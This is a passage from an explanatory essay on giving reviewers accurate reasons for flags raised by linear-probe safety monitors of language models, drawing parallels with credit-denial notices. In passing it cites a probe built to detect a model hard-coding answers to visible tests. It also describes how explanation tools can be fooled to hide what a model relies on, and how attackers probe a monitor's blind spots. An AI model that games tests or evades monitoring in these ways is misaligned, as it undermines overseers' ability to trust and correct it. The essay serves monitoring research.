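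If each feature is compared with zero, exploit code is the main reason for the flag. That would mislead a reviewer, because security conversations that the monitor allows contain almost as much exploit code as this one. If each feature is compared with its value in the typical allowed case, the main reason is the direct instructions for using the code, which account for 1.05 of the 1.6 points, and exploit code drops to third place.

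The unnamed remainder is the second-largest contribution. It makes up nearly a fifth of the gap between this case and an allowed one, though it was less than a tenth of the total when the comparison was with zero. A lender could not lawfully omit such a factor, because the notice must include every principal reason. Nor could the lender properly state it, because "something the model measured" is not a specific reason. Credit law doesn't bind the operator of a safety monitor, but the same two problems arise. If the operator omits the remainder, the three named concepts look like the whole explanation when they account for only 1.3 of the 1.6 points. Scaling them up to add to 100% would make the omission even harder to notice.

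### How large the remainder can get

The remainder can be larger than any of the listed reasons. Tiwari and colleagues tried to explain a probe that detects when a model cheats by writing code that hard-codes the answers to visible tests. They used an autoencoder that other researchers had trained on the same layer of the same model, Qwen3-8B. Only 26% of the probe's margin came from the activations as the autoencoder rebuilt them, and 74% came from the error, the difference between the real and rebuilt activations. Removing the concepts most closely aligned with the probe changed about a third of its predictions when it ran on the rebuilt activations, but almost none when it ran on the real ones. A list of reasons drawn from those concepts could have looked sensible while accounting for only about a quarter of the probe's margin.

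An engineer can't use published autoencoder quality scores to predict w·e, the reconstruction error's contribution to a probe's score. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, finds that papers use "dark matter" for several different measurements of what autoencoders miss, so their figures can't be compared directly. Most of these figures describe how well an autoencoder rebuilds activations in general. A probe depends on a single direction, and the error may be large in that direction even if it is small overall. The only safe course is to compute w·e for the specific probe, both on the flagged case and on average.

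The remainder is also partly predictable. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found that a linear formula applied to the original activations could predict about half of the error and over 90% of its size. They also found that larger autoencoders mostly have high error on the same passages as smaller ones. If conversations on the same subject share some of the error, subtracting a reference case on that subject in the calculation above removes the shared part. But some kinds of text will probably have a large unnamed remainder every time, and the people who write them will keep getting incomplete reasons.

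An engineer can shrink this remainder by training the autoencoder on text from the monitor's own domain. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) did this for clinical text. The resulting autoencoders left a smaller error than general-purpose ones, and that error contained less that a linear formula could capture. A security monitor might benefit in the same way, but none of these studies tried it. Another option is to train a second autoencoder on the error, as *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) does when auditing models, but every concept found this way needs its own description and check. The most drastic option is to replace the monitor with one that uses only the concepts. The new monitor's score would have no remainder, but the monitor might make different mistakes from the original.

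### Combining the tokens

So far each case has had one set of activations, but a conversation has one set per token. The engineer should encode each token and then average the results, since the autoencoder learned its concepts from individual tokens. Averaging the activations before encoding them gives a different result because the encoder sets many values to zero.

If the monitor averages over tokens, the split stays exact, and the engineer can also break each contribution down by token. Suppose the direct-instructions concept has activations of 0, 0, 3 and 1 on a four-token message. The average is 1.0, as in the example above, and the third token supplied three quarters of it, so a reviewer can go straight to that word.

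A monitor that takes the peak of a running average avoids the dilution that makes a plain average fail on long prompts. Its score comes from a single stretch of text, so the engineer can split the score exactly. The reference case then needs its own stretch, most naturally the one where its score peaks. The reasons describe only the highest-scoring passage, which suits a reviewer with little time, but they may leave out context that makes the passage innocent.

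The score also splits exactly into contributions when the monitor uses only the last token's activations, as many probes do. Those activations depend on everything before that token, so they can summarise a long conversation. But every contribution then belongs to the last token, so the reasons can't show where in the conversation the problem began.

Tillman and Mossing took each concept's highest activation on any token and fitted a probe to these peaks. They found this step crucial for probes built on concepts but of little benefit for probes built on raw activations. That makes sense, because a peak in "exploit code" means that exploit code appeared somewhere in the conversation, while a peak in a single raw activation has no particular meaning. The score is still a weighted sum, and each reason can be traced to the token where its concept peaked. However, the peaks can come from different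 parts of the conversation. If a user pasted exploit code and later asked for step-by-step instructions for baking bread, "exploit code" and "step-by-step instructions" would both have high values, and the list of reasons would wrongly suggest that the two are connected.

Attention-based probes are harder to explain. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple version, in which one list of weights determines how much each token counts and another determines its score. The engineer can hold fixed how much each token counts and split the overall score into contributions from concepts. This explains the score but not why the monitor gave a particular passage more weight, which may be the more interesting question.

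### Grouping and ranking the concepts

Concepts from an autoencoder overlap more than a lender's variables do. A larger autoencoder may split exploit code into separate concepts for shell scripts, web attacks and memory corruption. *DECODE* also describes feature absorption, in which a concept seems to track an idea, but in some arbitrary cases a different concept is active instead. Near-copies may fill the list of reasons, as on a credit notice. An important reason can also split into ten pieces that are each too small to make the list.

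Adding up related contributions, as lenders do, solves both problems. Engineers can find related concepts by looking for directions that point nearly the same way, which is how *Scaling Monosemanticity* finds a concept's neighbours. If two directions of equal length are nearly parallel, a linear probe gives them nearly the same weight, so the merged concepts push the score the same way. Engineers can also merge concepts that tend to be active together, but then they risk merging things a reviewer needs to tell apart. For example, exploit code and security vocabulary usually appear together. If engineers merged them into "cybersecurity content", the two would contribute 2.8 points in the comparison with zero and 0.25 in the comparison with the typical allowed case, and the reviewer could no longer see whether the conversation contained any code.

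Merging related concepts can also hide a conflict between them. If one concept adds 0.8 to the score and another subtracts 0.7, the group shows 0.1 and looks irrelevant, so it helps to check the signs before merging. It also helps to choose the groups before looking at any particular flag, because an operator who groups afterwards can move an awkward reason up or down the list. The remainder should stay outside all groups.

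The ranking should use contributions rather than weights, because a concept with a large weight contributes nothing to a conversation in which it isn't active. Tiwari and colleagues demonstrate the difference with a truthfulness probe on Gemma-2-9B. Only 3 of the 16 concepts with the largest weights were also among the 16 they selected by combining weight with activation. They then removed each set from the model's activations while it answered "True" or "False" to factual statements. Removing the concepts with the largest weights changed 6% of answers, and removing those selected by weight and activation changed 18%.

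A monitor's operator has to judge how many reasons to list. Lenders stop at about four, which keeps the list easy to read. The operator could instead list reasons until they cover, say, 80% of the difference. In the example, direct instructions and the remainder cover that much, but a list that leaves out the remainder needs all three named concepts. Lenders also list only what counted against the applicant. A monitor's reviewer would benefit from also seeing what counted against flagging, such as a concept for authorised testing that lowered the score but not enough to prevent the flag.

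The finished list explains the monitor's score, not the language model's behaviour. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced a toxicity probe's score back through the small model Gemma-2-2B to the features that produced it, and separately traced the next word the model would write. Removing the features that mattered only to the probe lowered its average score from 103 to 41 and never changed the next word. Removing the features that mattered only to the next word changed that word every time but barely moved the probe's score. The separation was less clean for truthfulness, where removing the probe-only features changed the next word a quarter of the time.

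Concepts' contributions add up in the monitor's score, but their effects may not add up in the model. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) points out that later computation can make the effects of two concepts reinforce or suppress each other. A reviewer can therefore use "direct instructions, 1.05" to explain why the monitor flagged the case, but not to infer what the model was about to do.

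### Monitors designed to be readable

All of this work explains probes built for accuracy. Some researchers instead design monitors to be readable from the start, though these might catch less.

Oldfield and colleagues' polynomial probe starts from a linear probe and adds terms for pairs of activations, then triples, up to groups of five. Each pair contributes a weight times the product of its two activations, so the score still splits exactly into contributions from single activations and groups of them. On a large set of harmful and harmless prompts, the full polynomial had a slightly higher F1 than the linear probe on all four language models they tested, by 0.04 to 1.35 points. It also scored slightly higher than ordinary neural-network probes of similar size, whose scores don't split this way.

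Exact reasons can still be hard to read. For a prompt asking how to make a nuclear bomb, the linear and pair terms gave a score of 18.11, and the highest-ranked pairs of activations contributed about 0.005 each. The model has millions of possible pairs, and none of them has a name. Oldfield and colleagues acknowledge that the combinations are dense and hard for people to read, and suggest building polynomials on concepts instead. That could produce reasons that a plain linear monitor can't give, such as "exploit code together with direct instructions".

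More researchers have tried linear probes that use an autoencoder's concepts as their only inputs. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a typical method. It takes 900 harmful and 900 benign prompts, rescales each concept by its usual size, and fits a probe with a penalty that drives most weights to zero. It then sets the threshold so that at most 5% of benign validation prompts trigger a flag. Only the concepts with nonzero weights can be reasons for a flag, and their contributions account for the whole score.

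In the largest comparison of such probes with plain ones, Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes built on up to 128 concepts against five standard methods on raw activations. They used 113 yes-or-no tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to judging grammar. When they picked whichever method did best in validation, average accuracy was slightly lower with the concept probes among the choices than with the standard methods alone. Adding the concept probes didn't help with little training data or unbalanced classes either, and with wrong labels they did no better than a plain probe.

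The concept probes often did worse on data unlike the training data. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", a single concept had an AUC (the chance that a positive example scores above a negative one) of 0.99 on English prompts. Its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the prompts into French, because the concept wasn't active on the French phrase. This matters to a monitor's developer because people who want to get past the monitor will look for inputs that its training data didn't cover.

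Tillman and Mossing's results are more favourable, and their tasks are closer to safety monitoring. On passages that experts had labelled for harassment and violence, probes on peak concept activations did better than probes on raw activations. With all the training data, 10 concepts were enough for competitive accuracy on harassment, and a person could read a list that short. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) also reports that concepts did better than probes on raw activations in most of its tasks.

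Much of the disagreement seems to come from what the concept probes are compared with. They won on 2.2% of Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets when limited to the last token. The figure rose to 19.6%, on a subset of 60 datasets, when they could use each concept's peak over the whole text, as in Tillman and Mossing's work. It fell to 8.7% once the raw-activation probes could also use the whole text, through attention. Tillman and Mossing did not test an attention-based probe, so part of the advantage they found may come from the concept probes using more of the text. They also found that concept probes carried over less well than plain ones to a new language or conversation format in two of four tests.

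Shortening the list of reasons can make a monitor less accurate. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) predicted when the small model GPT-2 would fail at a sentence-completion task. With 100 concepts, far more than anyone would read, the AUC was 0.927, almost the same as the 0.929 from raw activations. With 10, it was 0.837, no better than with a single concept. The task has little to do with safety, but it illustrates the choice between accuracy and a readable list.

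On this evidence, an operator with a good plain probe has little reason to replace it just to get readable reasons. The operator can keep the probe, use the concepts only to explain its scores, and report the remainder that the concepts don't explain. If the remainder is as large as it was for the cheating detector, this approach no longer works, and a slightly less accurate monitor with complete reasons may be the better choice, at least when a flag could lead to someone losing their account.

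Some monitors don't assign weights to concepts. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) builds a toxicity detector by finding the few concepts that are active much more often in toxic texts than in clean ones. The detector flags a text if any of these concepts is active on any token. The reason for a flag is therefore the active concept and the token where it appears, and reviewers don't have to choose a reference case or rank contributions. The detector's F1 exceeded 0.90 in English, and concepts found in English also worked in many other languages, especially in the larger of the two models tested.

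Half of the test texts were toxic, though. If a detector caught 90% of toxic texts and wrongly flagged 10% of clean ones, its F1 on such a test would be 0.90. In traffic where one text in a thousand is toxic, fewer than one in a hundred of its flags would be right. Such a rule is also crude. In the invented example, it would flag the typical allowed conversation, where all three concepts are active. *ConceptGuard* (2025) applies logical rules to named concepts. These rules could in principle require two concepts to be active together, but the system is a proof of concept on a single early layer. *NExT-Guard* (2026) uses selected concepts to stop harmful answers while the model is still writing them. It reports that these concepts are active on the words that matter, while a detector trained on word-by-word labels reacted too readily.

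*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) trains one network, without using the model's activations, to classify a prompt as safe or unsafe and to mark the words that justify the decision. Its accuracy is at or near the best published results on three sets of prompts. Marked words are easier to read than any list of concepts. But the network predicts the marks as a second output, so they don't add up to the score, and there is no remainder to show a reviewer when they leave something out.

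## Testing whether the stated reasons are true of the monitor

A reviewer may read "direct instructions, 1.05" as the main reason for a flag. For that to be true, 1.05 has to be the amount that the "direct instructions" concept contributed to the score. The concept has to respond to direct instructions, not to something that often accompanies them. The instructions in this conversation also must have caused the flag, meaning that the monitor would have given a lower score without them.

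For a linear monitor, checking the number is simple arithmetic because the split is exact. The name and the cause need evidence, because the monitor is linear in the activations but not in the text. A language model computes the activations, and each word can change how the model processes later words, so a list of reasons can add up exactly and still misdescribe the conversation.

### Checking the names and editing the text

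A concept's name is a guess based on the texts where the concept was most active. To test the name, an engineer shows it to a judge, either a person or another language model, along with texts that weren't used to choose it, some of which activate the concept. The judge predicts which ones do. If half of the texts activate the concept, random guessing gives 50% accuracy on average.

The result depends heavily on which active and inactive texts the judge is given. If the inactive texts are about cooking and the active ones are about hacking, the judge would do about equally well whether the concept was named "exploit code", "direct instructions" or "security vocabulary". The inactive texts should therefore be about security too. The active texts should include some in which the concept is only moderately active, because the name came from the strongest examples and the concept may be much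 less active in a flagged conversation.

The judge's mistakes also show how the reason could mislead. If the concept is active on any numbered list, some users will get a reason that doesn't describe what they wrote. If the concept misses instructions in French, as the "living room" concept missed the French phrase in Kantamneni and colleagues' tests, the instructions may still raise the score, but the explanation will attribute the increase to another concept or to the unnamed remainder.

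To find out whether the instructions caused the flag, the engineer can remove them and score the text again. Deleting them is easiest, but the gap may make the conversation unlike anything in the monitor's training data, and the score may change for that reason alone. Rewriting them as a description is safer. For example, "Run this script, then restart the server" could become "the attackers ran a script and restarted the server", which keeps the subject but no longer tells anyone what to do.

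The invented conversation in the previous section scored 2.2, against a threshold of 1.5. If rewriting it brings the direct-instructions concept down to its typical level, the contributions imply that the score will fall by 1.05 to 1.15, and the monitor will no longer flag the conversation. If the score falls only to 1.9, the engineer can split the new score into contributions to see why. If the concept has hardly moved, its name is probably wrong, or the rewriting left some instructions in. But the concept may have fallen as expected while exploit code rose by 0.4 and the remainder by 0.35, because the model now processes the rest of the conversation differently. In that case the name and the arithmetic are both right, but removing the instructions isn't enough to clear the flag.

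The engineer should also rewrite an unrelated passage of similar length. If that lowers the score just as much, the first result is no evidence about the instructions.

Engineers can also test an intermediate step by switching off features inside the language model and watching the monitor's score. When Palit and colleagues did this in the experiment described earlier, a toxicity probe's score in Gemma-2-2B fell sharply. In the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, the same procedure left a truthfulness probe's average score unchanged at 0.11. Tracing a score back to features can therefore produce a list of features that don't change the score when switched off.

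A reason can also pass every test when the flag itself is wrong. Palit and colleagues give the example of a harassment report that neutrally quotes an abusive message. A toxicity monitor might flag the report because of the quotation. "Toxic language" would correctly name what triggered the flag, and removing the quotation would clear it, but a reviewer should still dismiss the flag.

### Three measures that can disagree

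Researchers call this kind of accuracy faithfulness, and they have proposed many ways to measure it. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare three common ones:

infidelity = average of (predicted change in score − actual change in score)²

sufficiency = full score − score with only the named features

comprehensiveness = full score − score without the named features

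Infidelity applies to the numbers an explanation gives for each feature's contribution to the score. An engineer changes the input in various ways, uses these contributions to predict how far the score should move, and averages the squared errors, so lower is better. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness apply to the features that the explanation names. Sufficiency is how far the score drops when only those features are kept, which should be low, and comprehensiveness is how far it drops when they are removed, which should be high.

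Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of these three tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, even though all three seem like reasonable tests of the same thing. Their example is a score built from four features, here called A, B, C and D. The score is 20 when all four are present. Removing A alone lowers it by 12, B by 3, C by 2 and D by 1. Each explanation gives a contribution for each feature and names the two largest.

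| Contributions given to A, B, C, D | Features named | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | A and B | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | B and C | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | C and D | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation does best on one measure. The explanation that lists A and B perfectly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, but A and B by themselves produce a score of only 1. A affects the score a lot when the other features are present and very little when they are missing.

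This conflict arises only when features interact in the score. In a linear monitor, removing a concept (setting it to its reference value) lowers the score by exactly that concept's contribution, whatever the values of the other concepts. The exact list of contributions therefore has an infidelity of zero, and its largest entries also do best on sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The choice of measure starts to matter when the engineer removes passages of text instead of concepts.

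Shanklin and colleagues argue that "faithful" only requires an explanation to be accurate about the model's behaviour, and leaves open what the explanation claims, so they don't try to find one correct measure. The reason "direct instructions" could mean that the flag depends on the instructions, or that the instructions would have been enough to cause it. The right measure is therefore the one that tests what the reader will take the reason to mean. A reviewer deciding whether a flag depends on one ambiguous passage needs comprehensiveness. A developer who suspects that the monitor flags certain phrases wherever they appear needs sufficiency. If the number appears beside the reason, someone should check infidelity as well.

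### When factors matter only in combination

Interactions between factors can also lead a lender to name the wrong ones, even with a method designed to handle interactions. Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values to choose the reasons for a refusal, comparing the refused applicant with an approved one. Shanklin and colleagues test this idea on an invented applicant with four problems. A short credit history and high card use together add 4 to the model's log-odds of default (the score before the sigmoid), but neither adds anything without the other. Missed payments add 3 on their own, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

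| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in the score if the lender corrects this factor alone |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High card use | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The Shapley method splits the joint effect of 4 equally, so a notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either omitted factor would help more than correcting either listed one. If the credit bureau had misreported the applicant's card use, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check for the error.

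Ranking the factors instead by how much the score falls when each one alone changes fails in a different case, as Shanklin and colleagues point out. Suppose the model adds the 4 points if either factor is present. Correcting only the credit history or only the high card use changes nothing, because the other still triggers the penalty. The ranking would give both factors zero and leave out a penalty larger than either of the others.

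Each factor gets a Shapley value of 2, whether both factors are required for the penalty or either one is enough. An applicant who reads these values can't tell whether correcting the card use would lower the score by 4 or by nothing.

A linear monitor can't combine its concepts in this way, but the language model underneath can combine passages. Someone might paste a piece of code in one message and ask in another how to run it on a machine they don't own. Each message might score low on its own. To detect the effect of such combinations, the engineer has to remove passages together as well as one at a time. Testing every combination of four passages takes only 16 versions of the conversation, including the original, but the number doubles with each extra passage.

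### Why contributions don't reveal what an edit would do

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the ambiguity in the credit example is general. The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its contributions add up to the score minus the average score of the reference cases. It is linear if, for any model that sums a separate function of each feature, each feature's contribution depends only on that feature's function. Shapley values have both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which some lenders use for neural networks.

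Suppose someone sees a feature's contribution and wants to know how the score responds to changes in that feature near the case at hand. The score might rise as the feature increases, or it might fall. Any rule for deciding between these has a sensitivity, the chance of recognising a fall when there is one, and a specificity, the chance of recognising a rise when there is one. Both are for the model on which the rule does worst. The theorem states that for any such rule:

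specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which reaches this limit. Without knowing more about the model, nobody can be sure that reading the contributions does better than guessing.

The proof assumes that some of the reference cases lie outside the neighbourhood of interest, as they nearly always do, and that the models under consideration are flexible enough to behave in any chosen way near the case and differently elsewhere. The contribution depends on the scores at both the case and the reference cases, so one can fix the model's behaviour near the case and change it further out until the contribution takes any chosen value. A feature can therefore have a large positive contribution even though increasing it lowers the score, or a contribution of zero even though it matters a lot.

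In a linear monitor, the weight on an activation is the same for every input, so anyone who knows the weight knows how a change in that activation would affect the score. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the step from activations to score. It does cast doubt on explanations that use Shapley values or Integrated Gradients to attribute a flag to words or passages, because the language model that turns text into activations is flexible in the way the proof requires. The theorem concerns features that vary continuously, though Bilodeau and colleagues note that the proof extends to discrete features with more than a few values. A passage has only two values, present or absent, but the credit example shows that the same ambiguity can arise there.

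The theorem concerns the worst case, so the methods might do better on real models. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They checked whether a feature's contribution could show whether raising or lowering the feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that examine only the model's behaviour near the case sometimes did much better on the tables, but every method was close to guessing on the images.

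They recommend testing the model directly by changing a feature and running the model again, as often as necessary. For ten pixels that might contain a watermark, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a dependence over 90% of the time, without false alarms. An engineer can apply the same principle by rewriting a flagged passage and rescoring it, usually with far fewer runs because the engineer has a few particular passages in mind. The engineer should probably also treat each passage as one unit. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that contributions from single features can fail even for very simple functions if just one group of features is correlated, and that using contributions from groups can avoid this problem.

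### Tests of the tools lenders use

The most detailed evidence on how explanation tools perform in a real setting comes from credit. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, a study by FinRegLab with Stanford researchers, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) tested commercial and free tools. They trained models on records from a US credit bureau, treated anyone with a predicted default risk above 10% as refused, and picked 3,000 refused applicants. Each tool had to identify the four features that contributed most to each refusal.

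The two kinds of tools were SHAP and LIME. SHAP estimates Shapley values. LIME makes altered copies of a case, runs the model on them and fits a small linear model to the results. This makes it a local version of the imitation method that FinRegLab later advised against.

One test compared the refused applicant with another who closely matched them on the four named features. If those features explain the refusal, the model should refuse both. The other test measured how many refused applicants the model would approve if those four features were improved. The table gives averages for the two complex models, which use hundreds of features, and for a simple logistic regression. The SHAP row covers the tools that ranked features by how much each contributed to the refusal.

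| How the four features were chosen | Complex models: look-alikes accepted | Complex models: approved after improvement | Logistic model: look-alikes accepted | Logistic model: approved after improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| At random | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

On the complex models, SHAP's features were much more informative than random ones, while LIME's were only slightly better. The model refused 72% of LIME's look-alikes, which might have seemed fairly good without the random features for comparison. The set-up also mattered. One SHAP tool did far worse than the four in the table, with 24% of look-alikes accepted. Unlike those four, it ranked features by absolute size, so an applicant's strengths could take up places on the list of reasons for refusal.

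The two tests resemble sufficiency and comprehensiveness, and they can disagree in practice as well as in theory. On the logistic model, SHAP did better on the look-alike test and LIME on the improvement test. On the complex models, SHAP's four features nearly always picked out people the model would refuse, but improving all four led to approval for at most 15% of applicants, even with the best tool.

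Blattner and colleagues attribute this gap partly to correlations between features. Someone who matches an applicant on four features tends to match on many related ones too, but improving those four leaves the related ones unchanged. Some applicants were also far above the 10% limit. The named features therefore described well what kind of applicant the model refused, but changing them alone seldom reversed the decision. Reasons for a monitor's flags may well have the same weakness, because a conversation about an attack usually contains many related signs of its subject, and removing one leaves the rest.

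This study had no known right answer, so it could only compare the tools with one another and with chance. It also could not test the wording of reasons, because the credit bureau required the features' descriptions to be masked. A monitor's operator would need to test the features' names as well, and for concepts from an autoencoder the names are likely to be the weaker part of the explanation.

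### Whether the reasons survive retraining

After retraining a monitor, a developer may find that the stated reasons for flagging the same conversation have changed. Whether this is a problem depends on what the developer retrained.

If the developer retrains only the concept dictionary (the autoencoder that supplies the names), the probe and its score stay the same, so any change in the reasons must come from the dictionary. For example, one dictionary might rank "direct instructions" first, while another, equally good one spreads the same part of the score over "imperative sentences", "numbered steps" and "command-line text". The first name may still be accurate, but the operator shouldn't present it as the one thing the monitor detected. To run the test, the developer trains several dictionaries from different random starting points, matches their concepts by direction or by the texts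 that activate them, and counts how often each top reason reappears. The developer should also compare the size of the unnamed remainder across dictionaries.

If the developer retrains the probe and keeps the dictionary, a change in the reasons reflects a real change in the monitor. The old and new lists of reasons can both be accurate, each for its own probe. But if a reason appears with only two probes out of ten, it depends largely on chance in training, and a reviewer shouldn't treat it as a lasting fact about what the monitor detects.

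The closest evidence again comes from outside safety monitoring. When Blattner and colleagues applied the same kind of tool to different credit models, the overlap between the reasons for the same applicants never exceeded 30% and was often below 10%. Even on the same complex model, two SHAP tools agreed on only 1.8 of the four features on average. Sorting the features into 14 broader categories raised this to 2.25, so some of the disagreement was between nearly identical reasons.

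Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, trained a linear regression and a random forest on the same medical data. The two models agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ noticeably even for a patient on whom they agreed. These comparisons used different types of model, so retraining one probe on similar data may well change the reasons less. (Whether disagreement between equally good monitors is a ground for reversing a decision is a separate question, for an appeal.)

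Stable reasons can be uninformative too. In another experiment, Bordt and colleagues trained one classifier to detect breast cancer with 96% accuracy and another on random labels, from which it could learn nothing useful. The two classifiers' SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart. Retraining tests therefore can't replace the editing tests, which check each reason against the monitor's behaviour.

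### When the issuer prefers a misleading reason

An engineer debugging a monitor wants accurate reasons, but a company defending a decision might prefer reasons that nobody will challenge. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed how such a company could hide what its model relies on. LIME and SHAP both explain a model by running it on altered copies of real cases, and these copies often look unlike real data. Slack and colleagues trained a detector to recognise the copies, then built a classifier around it. The classifier predicted reoffending from race alone for real defendants in a set of Florida criminal records, but switched to an irrelevant feature whenever the detector recognised an altered copy. They report that the standard explanation software then failed to mark race as important for any of the test cases.

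Later work has confirmed this weakness and found others. In ten experiments with this kind of attack, *Rule of Thumb* (2026) found that LIME and SHAP ranked the sensitive feature first in at most 5% of cases, with one exception. The new method proposed in the paper did identify the feature. *The Unseen Hand* (2026) describes an attack that reduces a protected feature's SHAP value almost to zero and still passes standard fairness checks. A vendor may also be able to hide a feature's influence without a model that behaves differently under test. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) shows that changing how the data encode a feature such as race, before any training, can make that feature look less important.

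The trick with altered copies doesn't work against the exact split of a linear monitor's score, because the split uses the monitor's weights and activations directly. It can work against the editing tests, which run the monitor on altered text. If an outside examiner crudely deletes words from conversations, the operator can easily recognise them as tests, so natural rewriting guards against deception as well as misleading scores. The trick with encoding has a closer parallel in the exact split, because an operator can choose a dictionary that divides an embarrassing concept into ten small ones, and every contribution will still be correct.

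Bordt and colleagues argue that an issuer with something to hide seldom needs to cheat, because it can choose the explanation method and its settings, the model and the reference data, and defend each choice as reasonable. In one of their examples, replacing a reference group of similar people with the whole dataset moved almost all the credit for a decision from one feature to another. They expect much of this criticism not to apply to models that people can read directly, but they knew of no research testing such models against a dishonest issuer. A linear monitor's score can be split exactly, which leaves no choice of explanation method, but the operator still chooses the reference case, the dictionary and the groups.

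People outside the company have trouble checking whether the stated reasons are true of the monitor. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) considers an auditor who doesn't trust the company giving the explanations. The company could publish the whole model, but a monitor's operator is unlikely to do so because it would help attackers. Otherwise, the auditor needs many cases close enough to one another for the same explanation to cover them. This may be possible with loan applicants, but long conversations are rarely similar enough.

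Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can run the system should ignore the issuer's explanations and test the system's decisions directly. For a safety monitor, the examiner could write pairs of conversations that differ only in the content under suspicion, submit them among ordinary traffic and compare the scores.

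## Giving reasons to the reviewer who decides on an alert

Suppose a monitor scores a million conversations, of which 100 are harmful. It catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, a lower rate than any monitor in Kramár and colleagues' comparison achieved on ordinary coding prompts. That is still about 1,000 wrong flags, so reviewers get about 1,090 flags, of which only about 8% are right.

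General measures of accuracy can hide this problem. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which examines the same problem in tools that predict violence, notes that the main validation studies of pretrial risk scores typically report AUC but rarely report the share of flags that are correct at the threshold in use.

A reviewer therefore spends most of the day clearing false positives. At a minute per flag the queue takes 18 hours, so speed matters. But a reviewer who dismissed every flag unread would be right 92% of the time and would let through every harmful case the monitor had caught. Reasons are worth showing if they help reviewers clear the 1,000 false positives faster or more reliably without dismissing any of the 90 correct flags.

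People are also more likely to miss things that rarely turn up. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the images were cancerous, the students missed 51% of those on average. Taking the majority vote of seven people made the results slightly worse, because when each person is wrong more often than right, the majority is wrong even more often. Researchers have found the same tendency in radiology and airport baggage screening, but the 51% figure won't carry over to a monitor's reviewers because the students weren't professionals.

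Epping and colleagues also tested a remedy on a platform where people label medical images, some of which are practice images that come with feedback. Raising the share of cancerous cells among the practice images from 20% to 50% reduced misses on the real images, where the share stayed at 20%. It also increased false alarms, which a monitor's operator would have to watch for with 1,000 harmless conversations in the queue.

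### Appropriate reliance, trust and speed

Appropriate reliance means telling right advice from wrong advice and acting on the difference, according to the definition that *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) takes up in its review of how researchers measure it. A flag is a piece of advice, so for a reviewer it means upholding right flags and dismissing wrong ones. Upholding a wrong flag is over-reliance, and dismissing a right one is under-reliance. Measuring it takes two numbers:

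share of right flags upheld = right flags upheld ÷ all right flags

share of wrong flags dismissed = wrong flags dismissed ÷ all wrong flags

Neither number is useful without the other, because a reviewer can score 100% on one of them by always giving the same answer. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) similarly argues that tests of how well people work with AI have to count catching its errors together with leaving its correct output alone.

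Reviewers can uphold most right flags and dismiss most wrong ones and still harm many users. Suppose a monitor raises 90 right flags and about 1,000 wrong ones, and reviewers uphold 90% of the right flags and dismiss 95% of the wrong ones. They then act against 81 harmful conversations and 50 harmless ones, so nearly four in ten of the people they act against did nothing wrong. To reduce that to one in ten, they would have to dismiss about 99% of the wrong flags.

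These shares don't measure whether the flag changed anyone's mind. To measure that, an experimenter asks for a decision before and after showing the advice. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first decisions that people correct when the advice is right. Relative self-reliance is the share of right first decisions that they keep when the advice is wrong.

Asking reviewers whether they trust the monitor is a poor way to learn how much they rely on it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI system did follow its advice more often, but their answers accounted for only 18% of the variation in what they did. Reviewers' confidence is also a poor guide to how well they catch errors. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing AI agents that wrote code. Their confidence was about the same on every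 task, although the share of defects they found varied a great deal. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defects they missed. A log of how often reviewers open an explanation would therefore not show that they are checking anything.

Reviewers' speed is easy to measure in seconds per flag, but the results can be misinterpreted because the fastest reviewers may have stopped reading.

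### Professionals with and without reasons

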